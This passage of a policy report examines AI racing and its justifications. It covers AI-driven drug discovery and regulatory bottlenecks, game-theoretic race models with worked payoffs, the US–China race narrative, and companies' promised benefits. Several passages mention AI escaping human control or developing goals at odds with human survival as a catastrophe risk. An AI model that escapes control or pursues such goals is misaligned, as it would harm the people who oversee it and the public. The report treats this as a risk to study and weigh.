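In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also expects problems to arise after discovery. He predicts that AI will greatly increase the flow of new drug candidates, including some for diseases that nobody has ever treated successfully. But he writes that a candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European drug approval system, partly because regulators assume that most candidates don't work or aren't safe. Without reform, he expects AI to "simply jam or overload this system".

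Amodei wants drug regulators to settle now what it would take for them to accept AI simulation or analysis in place of slow experiments, so that researchers don't keep running unnecessary tests for years after the better method works. Software might predict whether a drug is toxic, so that researchers could skip tests on several animal species. It might also pick the dose more accurately, so that a trial has fewer doses to compare. Researchers could recruit fewer people by using a "synthetic control arm", a comparison group built from existing data. For ageing and brain diseases in particular, he wants regulators to accept more surrogate endpoints, which are early signs, such as a change in the blood, used in place of outcomes that would take years to observe. He also asks for more flexible ways to approve drugs that work strikingly well from the start.

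Reforms like these could matter more than faster discovery. Accelerated approval is an existing American shortcut that often relies on surrogate endpoints. According to *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*, drugs that receive it get through clinical development about three years sooner than others, whereas halving a two-year search would save one year. The comparison somewhat overstates the shortcut's effect, since regulators grant it to drugs that already look promising. A drug may also improve a surrogate endpoint, such as a blood test result, without helping the patient. Amodei acknowledges the danger of "snake-oil drugs" but doesn't say how many bad approvals would be acceptable in exchange for speed.

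If he is right about the backlog, the argument that delay does harm gets weaker, at least until the reforms happen. When more candidates are waiting than the trial system can handle, a slower supply of new ones mostly shortens the queue. A stronger model could still help by finding better candidates to test first. Once the queue was gone, discovery would make up more of the total time, so the pace of AI would matter more.

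Governments could start on much of this without any new frontier model, although the parts that rely on simulation have to wait until the simulations are good enough. In the same essay, Amodei calls for compulsory outside testing of frontier models and a government power to block the ones that fail, so he doesn't treat faster medicine as a reason to leave AI unregulated. He says that AI brings new dangers very quickly, whereas in fields like medicine he worries more that regulators will hold up progress.

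### What AI had delivered by late 2026

As of October 2026, no drug discovered or designed by AI had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest was zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. Campbell (2026) reported in *EADV 2026* that zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 36.5 percent of patients after 16 weeks in a Phase III trial, compared with 13.9 percent for a rival pill. The FDA should decide on it by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

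How far zasocitinib counts as an AI drug is debatable. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered it, already knew which protein it wanted to block, and used physics simulations and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. Nimbus's head of research has said he would not use the term "first AI-approved drug". Either way, the software was specialised and couldn't do unrelated tasks such as writing an email.

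Rentosertib has a better claim, because AI proposed both the target and the molecule. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients who had idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 on placebo. That is encouraging for a small, short trial. The Phase III trial will follow about 320 patients for a year, with the main results due in October 2029. Insilico, the drug's developer, expects this stage to move at the usual pace. Its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said that the company takes 9 to 18 months to get to a candidate and that after that "you're moving with the speed of traffic", as Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026) reported.

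Insilico Medicine (2026) credits its own platform, Pharma.AI, for the drug. *Preliminary Phase 2a readout for a novel drug* dates the choice of target to 2019, and Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so neither drug depended on the race between large general models that followed. People who want to slow frontier development can fairly cite this, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because any drug close to approval in 2026 must be years old. The drugs that scientists are finding with today's general models will mostly reach patients in the 2030s, if at all, and until then nobody can compare them with the earlier drugs.

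There is some early evidence on whether AI picks better drugs. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compared projects at small drug companies and found that 75 percent of projects using AI got through Phase I, substantially more than at similar companies without it. In Phase II the two groups did equally well. If the better Phase I rate lasts, going from a half to three-quarters would raise the overall chance of approval from 6.7 percent to about 10, with nothing else changed. But Roland warns that the group using AI is small, and success rates across the industry haven't moved. AI hasn't made the industry as a whole faster either. Clinical development took 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025.

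General models have done more in the earlier stages of research. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe an AI agent that took five minutes to find which genes differ in activity between two sets of samples. Two laboratories quote 10 to 12 hours for the same job. A team of agents also reportedly designed nanobodies, small antibody-like proteins, against the Covid virus much faster than usual. Both examples used general models that existed by mid-2025, and none of the results described here depended on an unreleased frontier model. Specialised systems have also made lasting contributions to early-stage research, above all AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

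Mathematics is different because a proof can be used as soon as somebody has checked it, without anything like a ten-year trial. The same is true of much software. Amodei lists mathematics among the fields where AI models have recently improved about as much as they have at writing code, and the improvement in mathematics comes from general models. Pausing frontier development would therefore delay such benefits by nearly the full length of the pause. Some of the risks arrive just as quickly, which is why Amodei's main example of what the newest models can do is the threat to banks and infrastructure that Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's own models, revealed.

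### Specialised AI while superintelligence waits

Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* contains perhaps the fullest current plan for getting AI's benefits without the most dangerous systems. It would "close the Gates" to superintelligence and to uncontrollable artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and build many other forms of AI instead. The plan would prohibit systems that are at once smarter than people, able to do almost any task, and able to act on their own. A program that is superhuman at designing proteins but can't do anything else would stay legal and could keep improving. So would a general chatbot that helps a doctor read the literature but leaves the doctor to decide what to do with the answer.

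The proposal would be more convincing if it did not promise "all of the benefits without the risks". Some benefits may need a system that can plan and run years of research by itself, and people could also misuse specialised tools. The more modest claim that specialised tools could provide a large share of the medical benefits fits the record of drugs so far fairly well.

Others have proposed milder versions. Nature's *Why we must stop talking about artificial general intelligence* (2026) calls for tools that amplify human expertise rather than a race to replace people. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* says the company rejects the idea of a race to AGI and wants controllable technology that solves concrete problems. But Microsoft still intends to build something it calls superintelligence, and its promise about the purpose of that work doesn't commit it to stopping at any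 point.

The usual reply is that nobody can neatly separate the good capabilities from the dangerous ones. Amodei points to scaling laws, the observation that models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power. The improvement is in general ability, so a company that trains a larger model to help biologists also gets a model that is better at programming, and therefore at hacking. Specialised models cover only a small part of scientists' work. Hebenstreit and colleagues consulted eight senior biomedical researchers, for whom mental work such as analysing data and writing papers had taken up 73 percent of the time on their own projects. A system that only predicts how proteins fold can't help with most of that work.

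This is a strong objection to relying on specialised models alone, but a pause would also leave people with the general models they already have. Hebenstreit and colleagues estimated that the general AI available in August 2025 could double the speed of both mental and physical work once laboratories had fully adopted it. In their example, this would cut the three-year project to 19.5 months, while far more powerful future AI would cut it to 3.6 months. The 2025 models would therefore provide about half of the possible saving. The share may now be larger, because models have improved since then and most of the eight researchers thought the estimates of how much future AI would speed up designing and running experiments were too high. All eight also thought that the scientific community's ability to absorb the new tools would limit progress at least moderately. Laboratories that are still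 adopting existing models would therefore lose little, for a while, if newer ones were delayed.

It may be harder to keep the tools from becoming agents, meaning AI that acts on its own. LessWrong's *Tool AI* traces the idea of tool AI to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who thought agents were dangerous and unnecessary. His example was Google Maps, which works out a route and leaves the driving to the user. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky answered that tools would raise many of the same technical and safety problems, and the writer Gwern argued that tools tend to become agents because agents are more useful. Software now does the driving too, in cars that carry paying passengers. A biologist who has to approve every step of an analysis will be tempted to let the software run overnight without approval. A rule that allows powerful tools but forbids agents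 would have to withstand that temptation in every laboratory and company.

Waiting for a stronger model can also cause delays. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp criticise the plan to make superintelligence safe and then leave the world's other problems to it. They ask what happens if, for instance, AI-designed fusion power comes too late. Similarly, if a government put off paying for more clinical trial staff because it expected superintelligence to make them unnecessary soon, it would delay drugs that researchers have already found.

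## How the value of winning affects racing between developers

A developer might accept that slower work would do patients little harm and still hurry because a rival could finish first. How much it hurries then depends on how much better winning is than letting a rival win. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem. The model has no central planner, unlike Bostrom's later work on timing, in which a single planner chooses the launch date.

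### A race between two teams

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has an ability, c, and chooses a level of safety precautions, s, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so a winner that chose a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

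A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's abilities and one leads by Δ. The leader would like to take every precaution, but the follower can overtake it by taking fewer. If the leader's safety level is s, the follower has to go just below s − Δ. It then succeeds with a probability of about s − Δ, which is also what overtaking is worth to it, since a disaster counts as zero. If it holds back, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the follower values that at s(1 − e). So the follower gains by overtaking whenever

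s − Δ > s(1 − e), which means s > Δ/e.

To stay in front, the leader has to lower its safety to Δ/e. If Δ/e is 1 or more, the lead is big enough for the leader to take every precaution.

With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader's safety is only 0.2, so it has an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster. The follower could overtake only by dropping all precautions, which would make disaster certain. If e is 0.4, the leader's safety rises to 0.5. The follower could now overtake with a safety level of 0.3, but it would gain nothing, because holding back is also worth 0.3 (0.5 × 0.6). The technology and the lead are the same in both cases, so the risk falls from 80 percent to 50 percent only because the teams mind losing less.

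Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk of disaster when each team's ability is random. For two teams that have abilities between 0 and 1 and know each other's, their formula gives a risk of 67 percent at e = 1 and 42 percent at e = 0.5. If neither team knows its own ability or its rival's, the risks are 50 percent and zero. Knowing abilities raises the risk because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts precautions. Adding teams usually raises the risk too. With five teams that know each other's abilities, it is 83 percent at e = 1.

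These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, so it leaves out the possibility that customers prefer the safer product. The risk also falls when ability matters more, because skimping on precautions then gives a team less of an advantage.

### What a larger prize changes

Armstrong and colleagues fix the value of success at 1 and of disaster at 0, so their model can't be used to study what happens when someone promises a larger prize. In this report's extension of the model, a developer's own success is worth B, a rival's success is worth (1 − e)B, a disaster is worth −D, and a world in which nobody builds the AI is worth 0.

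A follower that overtakes replaces the leader's success with its own. That is worth eB more to it and matters with probability s, so it gains seB. But it also raises the chance of disaster by Δ, and each disaster costs it the prize as well as the damage, so it loses Δ(B + D). The two are equal when

s = Δ(B + D)/(eB),

which again can't go above 1. With D = 0, this is the original formula. With a lead of 0.2, it gives these results:

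| Prize (B) | Cost of disaster (D) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

Doubling the prize from 1 to 2 lowers safety from 0.4 to 0.3, but if the loss from a disaster grows in proportion to the prize, safety stays at 0.4. However large the prize, safety can't fall below Δ/e, because a disaster would destroy the prize too. Giving losers a larger share of the prize lowers e, which raises safety.

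The effect also depends on who would get the benefit. Suppose that part of the prize, W, goes only to the winner, while another part, V, reaches everyone whoever wins. The leader's safety is then Δ(V + W + D)/W. If W and D are both 1, the leader's safety is 0.4 when V is zero and 0.8 when V is 2. So in this model, a cure that would reach everyone is a reason to be careful, and only the promise of a benefit for the winner alone, such as a monopoly or military dominance, is a reason to race. The imagined Alzheimer's drug, with its patent, offers both kinds of benefit.

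*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the original model to study one way of sharing, in which companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits.

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the prize directly. Three companies each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Arriving earlier improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any of them wipes out all three. A company accepts another month of delay only if that month removes enough danger. Gan measures danger as a hazard, which is close to a probability when it is small. A racing company's threshold is

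Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly rate at which they discount later profits, κ is how much a month's head start improves the odds, and π is the share of the industry's value that only the winner gets. With three companies, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the threshold is about 8.3 percent a month. Discounting accounts for 0.75 points of this, because each company counts only a third of the danger it creates. The other 7.5 points come from the prize. If a common rule bound all three companies, the threshold would be 0.25 percent, since somebody would win the prize however slowly they all went.

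In Gan's main scenario, the racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe on the way. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 6 percent. If the companies still chose separately but speed had no effect on who won, the chance would be 12 percent. Halving the winner's share of the value would lower the racing companies' chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent. As in the extension above, their speed depends on the winner's share, so they would race just as fast if the prize and everything the losers keep both grew tenfold.

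Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then set κ so that the companies in the model would choose to go that fast. The model therefore can't show that the prize is why real companies hurry, but it does show that impatience and shared danger couldn't explain such a fast race by themselves. The prize's share of the extra risk is also unclear, because it depends on which change one makes first. The share is 91 percent if one first removes the contest, and 39 percent if one first makes each company count all the danger it creates.

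Safety rules that don't change the value of winning reduce risk less than one might hope. If every company had to use a quarter of its computing power for safety instead of a twentieth, the risk would fall only to 54 percent, partly because the companies would respond by racing faster. For the same reason, Gan doesn't expect the White House accord, which includes audits but no limit on the speed of development, to slow anyone down.

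### The case for racing

The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but their paper *Against racing to AGI* (2025) first sets out the case for it in detail. That case starts from four assumptions. The first is that somebody can soon build AGI, which the paper defines as AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of thinking. The second is that whoever controls AGI gains a "decisive strategic advantage", enough power to dominate everyone else. The third is that a country's safety and prosperity depend on who controls it. The fourth is that at least one rival is already racing or probably will. On these assumptions, losing to an authoritarian state that would use AGI to make its rule permanent could be an irreversible disaster.

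Someone who accepts all this may still think racing is too dangerous. Advocates of racing reply, much as Bostrom does, that safety research goes best when researchers have powerful systems to work with, so slowing AI would also slow safety research. They also expect AI to speed up AI research at some point, which could turn a small lead into a huge one. The argument that delay would lose some of AI's benefits gives them another reason to hurry.

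Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a lead makes caution possible. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) recount in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that he wanted the United States to build "a healthy lead", use part of it for safety work when the time came, and negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. The model of Armstrong and colleagues gives his argument some support, since a leader's safety rises with the size of its lead, Δ. But they treat the lead as given, so the model leaves out the risks a country takes to get one.

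Rendall and colleagues doubt that the plan would work. China might attack before the United States had finished, and an American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a would-be dictator at home. They add that the Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about keeping superintelligence under control. Such a government may never use its lead to work on safety.

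### Changing the payoffs

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put the case for racing into numbers and then revise them in three steps. The numbers are what each of two equally placed countries gets:

| Outcome for a country | Case for racing | Higher risks | Less chance of domination | Gains from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
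| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first column is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1. They count several ways a race could end in catastrophe, and better safety techniques would directly address only one of them, AI that escapes control. For example, a country that fears permanent subjection might start a war to stop its rival, and negotiating treaties or laws to prevent such a war takes time. Racing also weakens the safety research that is supposed to make it tolerable. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models. Much of their work is finding out when a system is too dangerous to build or release, which is of little use to a country that won't stop.

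Next, they lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not be able to dominate anyone. A lead of one generation may not be enough, and large leads are hard to keep. The companies' security is too weak to stop a determined state from stealing a model, and a country that expected to lose could sabotage or bomb its rival's data centres.

At this point they say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is true only in the sense that racing is no longer better in every case. A country in the third column gets 3 whether or not it races if its rival holds back, but does better by racing if its rival races. Even the slightest doubt that the rival will hold back would therefore be enough to make it race.

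The argument therefore depends on the last step, which raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. If both countries hold back, they can work together on safety research, agree on rules and check each other's compliance, which also makes war less likely. With the value at 5, each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the numbers matters. They decline to say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what. If the numbers in the last column are taken literally, though, a country does better by holding back when it sees more than a one in three chance that its rival will too. Inspections could therefore change a government's choice even if it cared only about its own country.

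In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow a disaster to be far worse than losing, and assume that a country that races runs a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. In a simplified version of their model, a country is sure to beat its rival if it races, and gets nothing if it pauses and its rival wins safely. It should still pause if it thinks a catastrophe would be more than about 5.7 times as bad as winning would be good, because at that ratio the expected value of racing is roughly zero (0.85 − 0.15 × 5.7).

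In their full model, two countries that are nearly level and fear losing more than they fear catastrophe will both race. If they fear catastrophe somewhat more, both would rather pause together, but each has to trust the other. If they fear it enough, each pauses whatever the other does. In another case, the leader pauses out of caution and the laggard takes the opportunity to race. A smaller advantage for the winner makes a pause easier to sustain, as in the other models.

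### Whether going fast serves the racer

Katja Grace thinks people confuse two questions, whether others are racing and whether racing is in anyone's interest. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026), she imagines a group of chess champions playing hard in a place where all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but they aren't in a chess tournament, and their strategy is badly mistaken. She then describes cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can get such a prize. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers, so the fact that other cities are pulling them in is little reason for a city to do the same.

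She presses the point because people use the race to justify imposing great risks on others and giving up on coordination. Both justifications hold only if going fast really is the better choice, since a rival who only mistakenly believes this might be talked out of it. In terms of the payoff table, she is suggesting that "both race" could be worse for a country than holding back alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention the same possibility in a footnote, noting that extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival.

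The image fits less well if the soldiers hidden in one city's horse would go on to sack all the other cities. A city that left its own horse outside would then still be in danger from its neighbours' horses, and it might think it could search a horse better than they could. But it would still have to compare the danger of bringing in its own horse with the danger of waiting, and knowing that its neighbours are pulling theirs in doesn't settle which is greater.

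Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, found a similar gap in Dario Amodei's essay on pacing, which argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) objected that Amodei fears AI will escape human control, but assumes when he discusses China that AI will obey whichever country builds it. This is partly unfair, because Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk losing control of AI, and that China could dominate democracies militarily if it kept control. Bauschard also asks what a country would lead in, by how much and for how long, since a country with a better model still needs factories, minerals and energy to build drones. That question is harder to answer. If a lead in models is worth less than people think, W is smaller and there is less reason to race.

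### How the story of a US–China race spread

Fears of losing an AI race to China took hold in the United States in 2017, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That year China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article in The Atlantic comparing the contest to the space race. Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

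Other companies soon found it useful to warn about competition from China. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell software to the military, urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China and won large contracts. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, whose members included many industry insiders, called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration introduced broad export controls the next year.

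Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warned that talk of a race could itself encourage developers to cut corners and could make conflict more likely. They also thought the talk reflected real changes, such as China's new ambitions.

As AI improved, the claimed value of winning the race grew. In 2024, Amodei and Aschenbrenner both published widely read essays saying that the first country to develop powerful AI could gain a lasting advantage over the others. That November, a congressional commission's top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* called the evidence for this recommendation threadbare. In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Werner (2024) noted that AI companies had earlier promised benefits for all humanity but now described a contest between nations that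 only one side could win. In the extended model, the companies had moved the promised benefits from V to W.

Some people who promoted the idea of a race stood to gain from it. Shortly after publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, invested mainly in energy, chips and data centres. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian bill on AI safety testing would let China take the lead. The publication Transformer accepts that other promoters believed what they said. Transformer's main funder, a foundation then called Open Philanthropy, also funded some of the think tanks that helped shape Biden's policy.

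By 2025, politicians of both parties spoke of the race as a fact. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Senate hearing where the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Altman, who was testifying, asked for sensible regulation "that does not slow us down".

People who wanted America to beat China in AI disagreed about what winning required. Biden's officials tried to keep advanced chips out of China. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips, and Nvidia, which makes them, said that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic wanted tighter export controls. Since people used the need to beat China to support opposite policies on chips, it can't have determined the policy by itself. It may have mattered more for domestic rules, where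 nearly everyone who invoked China asked for fewer rules or for rules that wouldn't slow companies down.

### What China is trying to do

The Chinese government's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer points out. It aims to spread AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government also hasn't pooled the country's computing power in one project, as a serious national attempt at AGI would require. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese developers compete in other ways, such as making models cheaper to run and putting them into physical machines, partly because they lack advanced chips. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, likewise found that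 Chinese officials are intent on wide domestic use of AI that the state can monitor and steer.

In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the research behind Transformer's article, goes further and calls the race for global dominance largely a fiction. He says the race to AGI that does exist is mostly between American companies. If he is right, Gan's model of three competing companies describes the situation better than a model of two countries does, and beating China is a poor reason for the American companies to hurry.

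But a government's economic plans don't show everything it wants, and Chinese companies have their own ambitions. Alibaba's chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment, which the American Enterprise Institute cited as evidence that a pause by the United States alone would give China a huge advantage. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of strong Chinese developers. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reported that by November 2026 the heads of Chinese AI companies were talking openly about AI that improves itself, and that Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". His impression is that these companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence.

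The US and China also compete over chips and supply chains, and for partners in Southeast Asia, according to CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026). The rivalry is real, but the case for racing depends on a stronger claim, that the Chinese state is rushing to build an AGI that would let it dominate the world. The evidence for that claim is much weaker.

Werner argues that if Chinese leaders came to believe what American companies say about the benefits of winning, they would logically try either to catch up or to stop AI development altogether, perhaps by moving against Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. There is little direct evidence so far that American talk has changed Chinese policy, but Transformer reports one small sign of its effect. When the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in 2025, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, a Chinese participant at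 a Shanghai conference said the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

Chinese officials have their own reasons to play down the race, since the United States uses it to justify export controls. The state magazine Beijing Review published *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (梁, 2026), which asks whether the leading powers can compete and cooperate without permanent confrontation. But in November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, went further and warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, although it did not call for slowing down. Four days later, after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI.

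## How AI companies use promised benefits in public and in lobbying

Besides warning about China, AI companies publish long descriptions of the good their technology will do. Sociologists were studying such promises in biotechnology and other fields long before ChatGPT. Their work suggests how a promise can advance a technology's development whether or not the promise comes true.

### How a promise becomes a requirement

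In the 1990s Harro van Lente, a Dutch innovation researcher, described a promise-requirement cycle. It begins when engineers or a company announce that a new technology could do something valuable. If funders believe them, the engineers get money and a few years before anyone expects a finished product. But the funders do eventually expect the promised result, so what began as a possibility becomes a requirement. Competitors see the money, assume that somebody will succeed, and start work too, and their spending makes the promise more believable.

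Moore's law is an example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. Chipmakers came to treat the forecast as a timetable because each expected its rivals to keep up and feared losing customers if it fell behind. The forecast stayed roughly accurate for decades partly because chipmakers worked hard to meet it.

Van Lente also co-wrote *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006), an editorial on the field that grew out of such work. Brown and Michael point out in *A Sociology of Expectations* (2003) that promises matter most before a technology reaches the market, when nobody can yet show that it is useful but investors have to keep funding it. They add that broken promises have sometimes badly damaged the credibility of whole professions and industries.

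AI companies need a great deal of money, and OpenAI openly connects the benefits it promises to its income. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) presents "abundance" as both part of the company's mission and what drives its business. OpenAI argues that as AI gets cheaper, more work becomes worth giving to it and more customers use it, which brings OpenAI revenue and a better idea of future demand.

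Promises may also help with recruitment. When Mark Zuckerberg announced Meta's plans for superintelligence in July 2025, Fortune (2025) described personal AI in smart glasses as a disappointing goal for such a large investment. It suggested that Meta could at least mention curing cancer, since even the best-paid researchers may need an inspiring mission. Zuckerberg's next long letter, a year later, discussed curing disease, but he may not have had recruits in mind, since he and his wife had been funding that goal for years.

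Once a company has made a promise, stopping starts to look like failure. Suppose it has raised money to build an AI that designs drugs by 2030, and in 2028 it halts training because a model looks dangerous. Its investors see a missed target, and its best researchers may leave for a rival that still expects to succeed. Governments can face a similar problem. *The Stories We Govern By*, by Oldenburg and Papyshev, cites a study by Bareis and Katzenbach of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach described a "lock-in" effect, in which investments require returns and governments have to deliver what they promised.

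This theory gives little indication of how strong the pressure is. Many promising technologies run out of money, and Brown describes biotechnology as swinging between hype and disappointment. A promise that is part of this cycle can still come true, as Moore's law shows, but the cycle is a reason to look closely at the dates in a promise and at what its author asks for in return.

### What four companies have promised

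Dario Amodei has written two of the best-known texts of this kind, *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024 and *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. Comparable statements from other companies include OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) and Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a letter by Zuckerberg from August 2026. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* in July 2026.

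| Author and date | Main benefits | When | Main policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2024 | 50–100 years of medical progress in 5–10 | The 5–10 years could start in 2026 | Democracies build AI quickly and deny rivals chips |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | Scientific discoveries, health advice, tutoring | Very small discoveries in 2026, larger ones from 2028 | Few new rules for today's AI |
| Amodei, January 2026 | A century of progress in a decade, growth of 10–20 percent a year | Powerful AI perhaps in 1–2 years | Transparency laws, chip export controls, taxes |
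| Hassabis, July 2026 | New drugs, clean energy, abundance | AGI probably in a few years | An American standards body that tests models |
| Meta, August 2026 | Personal agents and tutors, cures, more jobs | Superintelligence in the next few years | Wide distribution, early access for government |

Amodei's 2024 essay gives the most detailed argument for the benefits it promises. Amodei thinks that more than half of all progress in biology comes from major discoveries, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, that happen about once a year. The same few people often make these discoveries, and some could have been made much earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. He concludes that biology is short of talent, and that AI could supply enough to make such discoveries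 at least ten times as often. He doubts it could make them a hundred times as often, because experiments take time and some depend on the results of earlier ones.

His promise requires AI that does nearly everything a biologist does, including designing experiments and directing people to run them, not just better software for analysing data. In 2024 he argued that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and that a very effective drug might get through in about a year. He was less hopeful in June 2026, when he warned of a jammed approval system.

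In his 2024 essay, Amodei gives a date for the end of most diseases only on an "aggressive" timeline, which puts it between 2031 and 2036. That timeline starts with the arrival of "powerful AI", which he defines as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks and runs as millions of copies. In 2024 he thought it might arrive as early as 2026. In January 2026, using the same definition, he said it could be as little as one or two years away, though possibly much further, which moved his earliest date to 2027 or 2028. One delay of that size means little, especially as he had never said that 2026 was likely. But a date that kept moving back like this would keep investors and legislators in a hurry for much longer than a year or two.

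Amodei's most competitive policy proposal concerns democracy and peace, where he promises least from AI, rather than medicine. In 2024 he saw "no strong reason" to believe that AI would favour democracy and peace as it would favour health. He therefore proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in powerful AI, partly by "scaling quickly", and then offer other countries a share of the benefits. He thought market forces would deliver many of the other benefits anyway, which was one of his reasons for usually talking about risks instead.

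By 2026 Amodei was treating AI's benefits as a source of danger. He warned that growth of 10 to 20 percent a year might come with the loss of half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years, and with personal fortunes in the trillions of dollars. He also called AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation would find it very hard to restrain it. He had lobbied for chip export controls and modest safety laws, and he blamed the opposition to them in Washington on the trillions of dollars a year at stake. If he is right, expected profits have done more to protect the AI race from limits than any promise of cures. He saw some of this first-hand as a lobbyist, but he was also explaining his own defeats. He concluded that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable", but eight months later he called for pacing.

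OpenAI promised less and asked for very little regulation. It described two schools of thought. In the first, AI is like earlier technologies and ordinary policy can handle it, so today's systems should spread everywhere with few new rules and without a "50-state patchwork" of laws. In the second, superintelligence arrives faster than society can adapt. OpenAI doubts that typical regulation can do much in that case, and would rather work closely with the executive branches of several governments. Both views leave American state legislatures with little to do. Still, OpenAI called the risks of superintelligence "potentially catastrophic" and thought research could help decide whether the whole field should slow down as it approached AI capable of improving itself.

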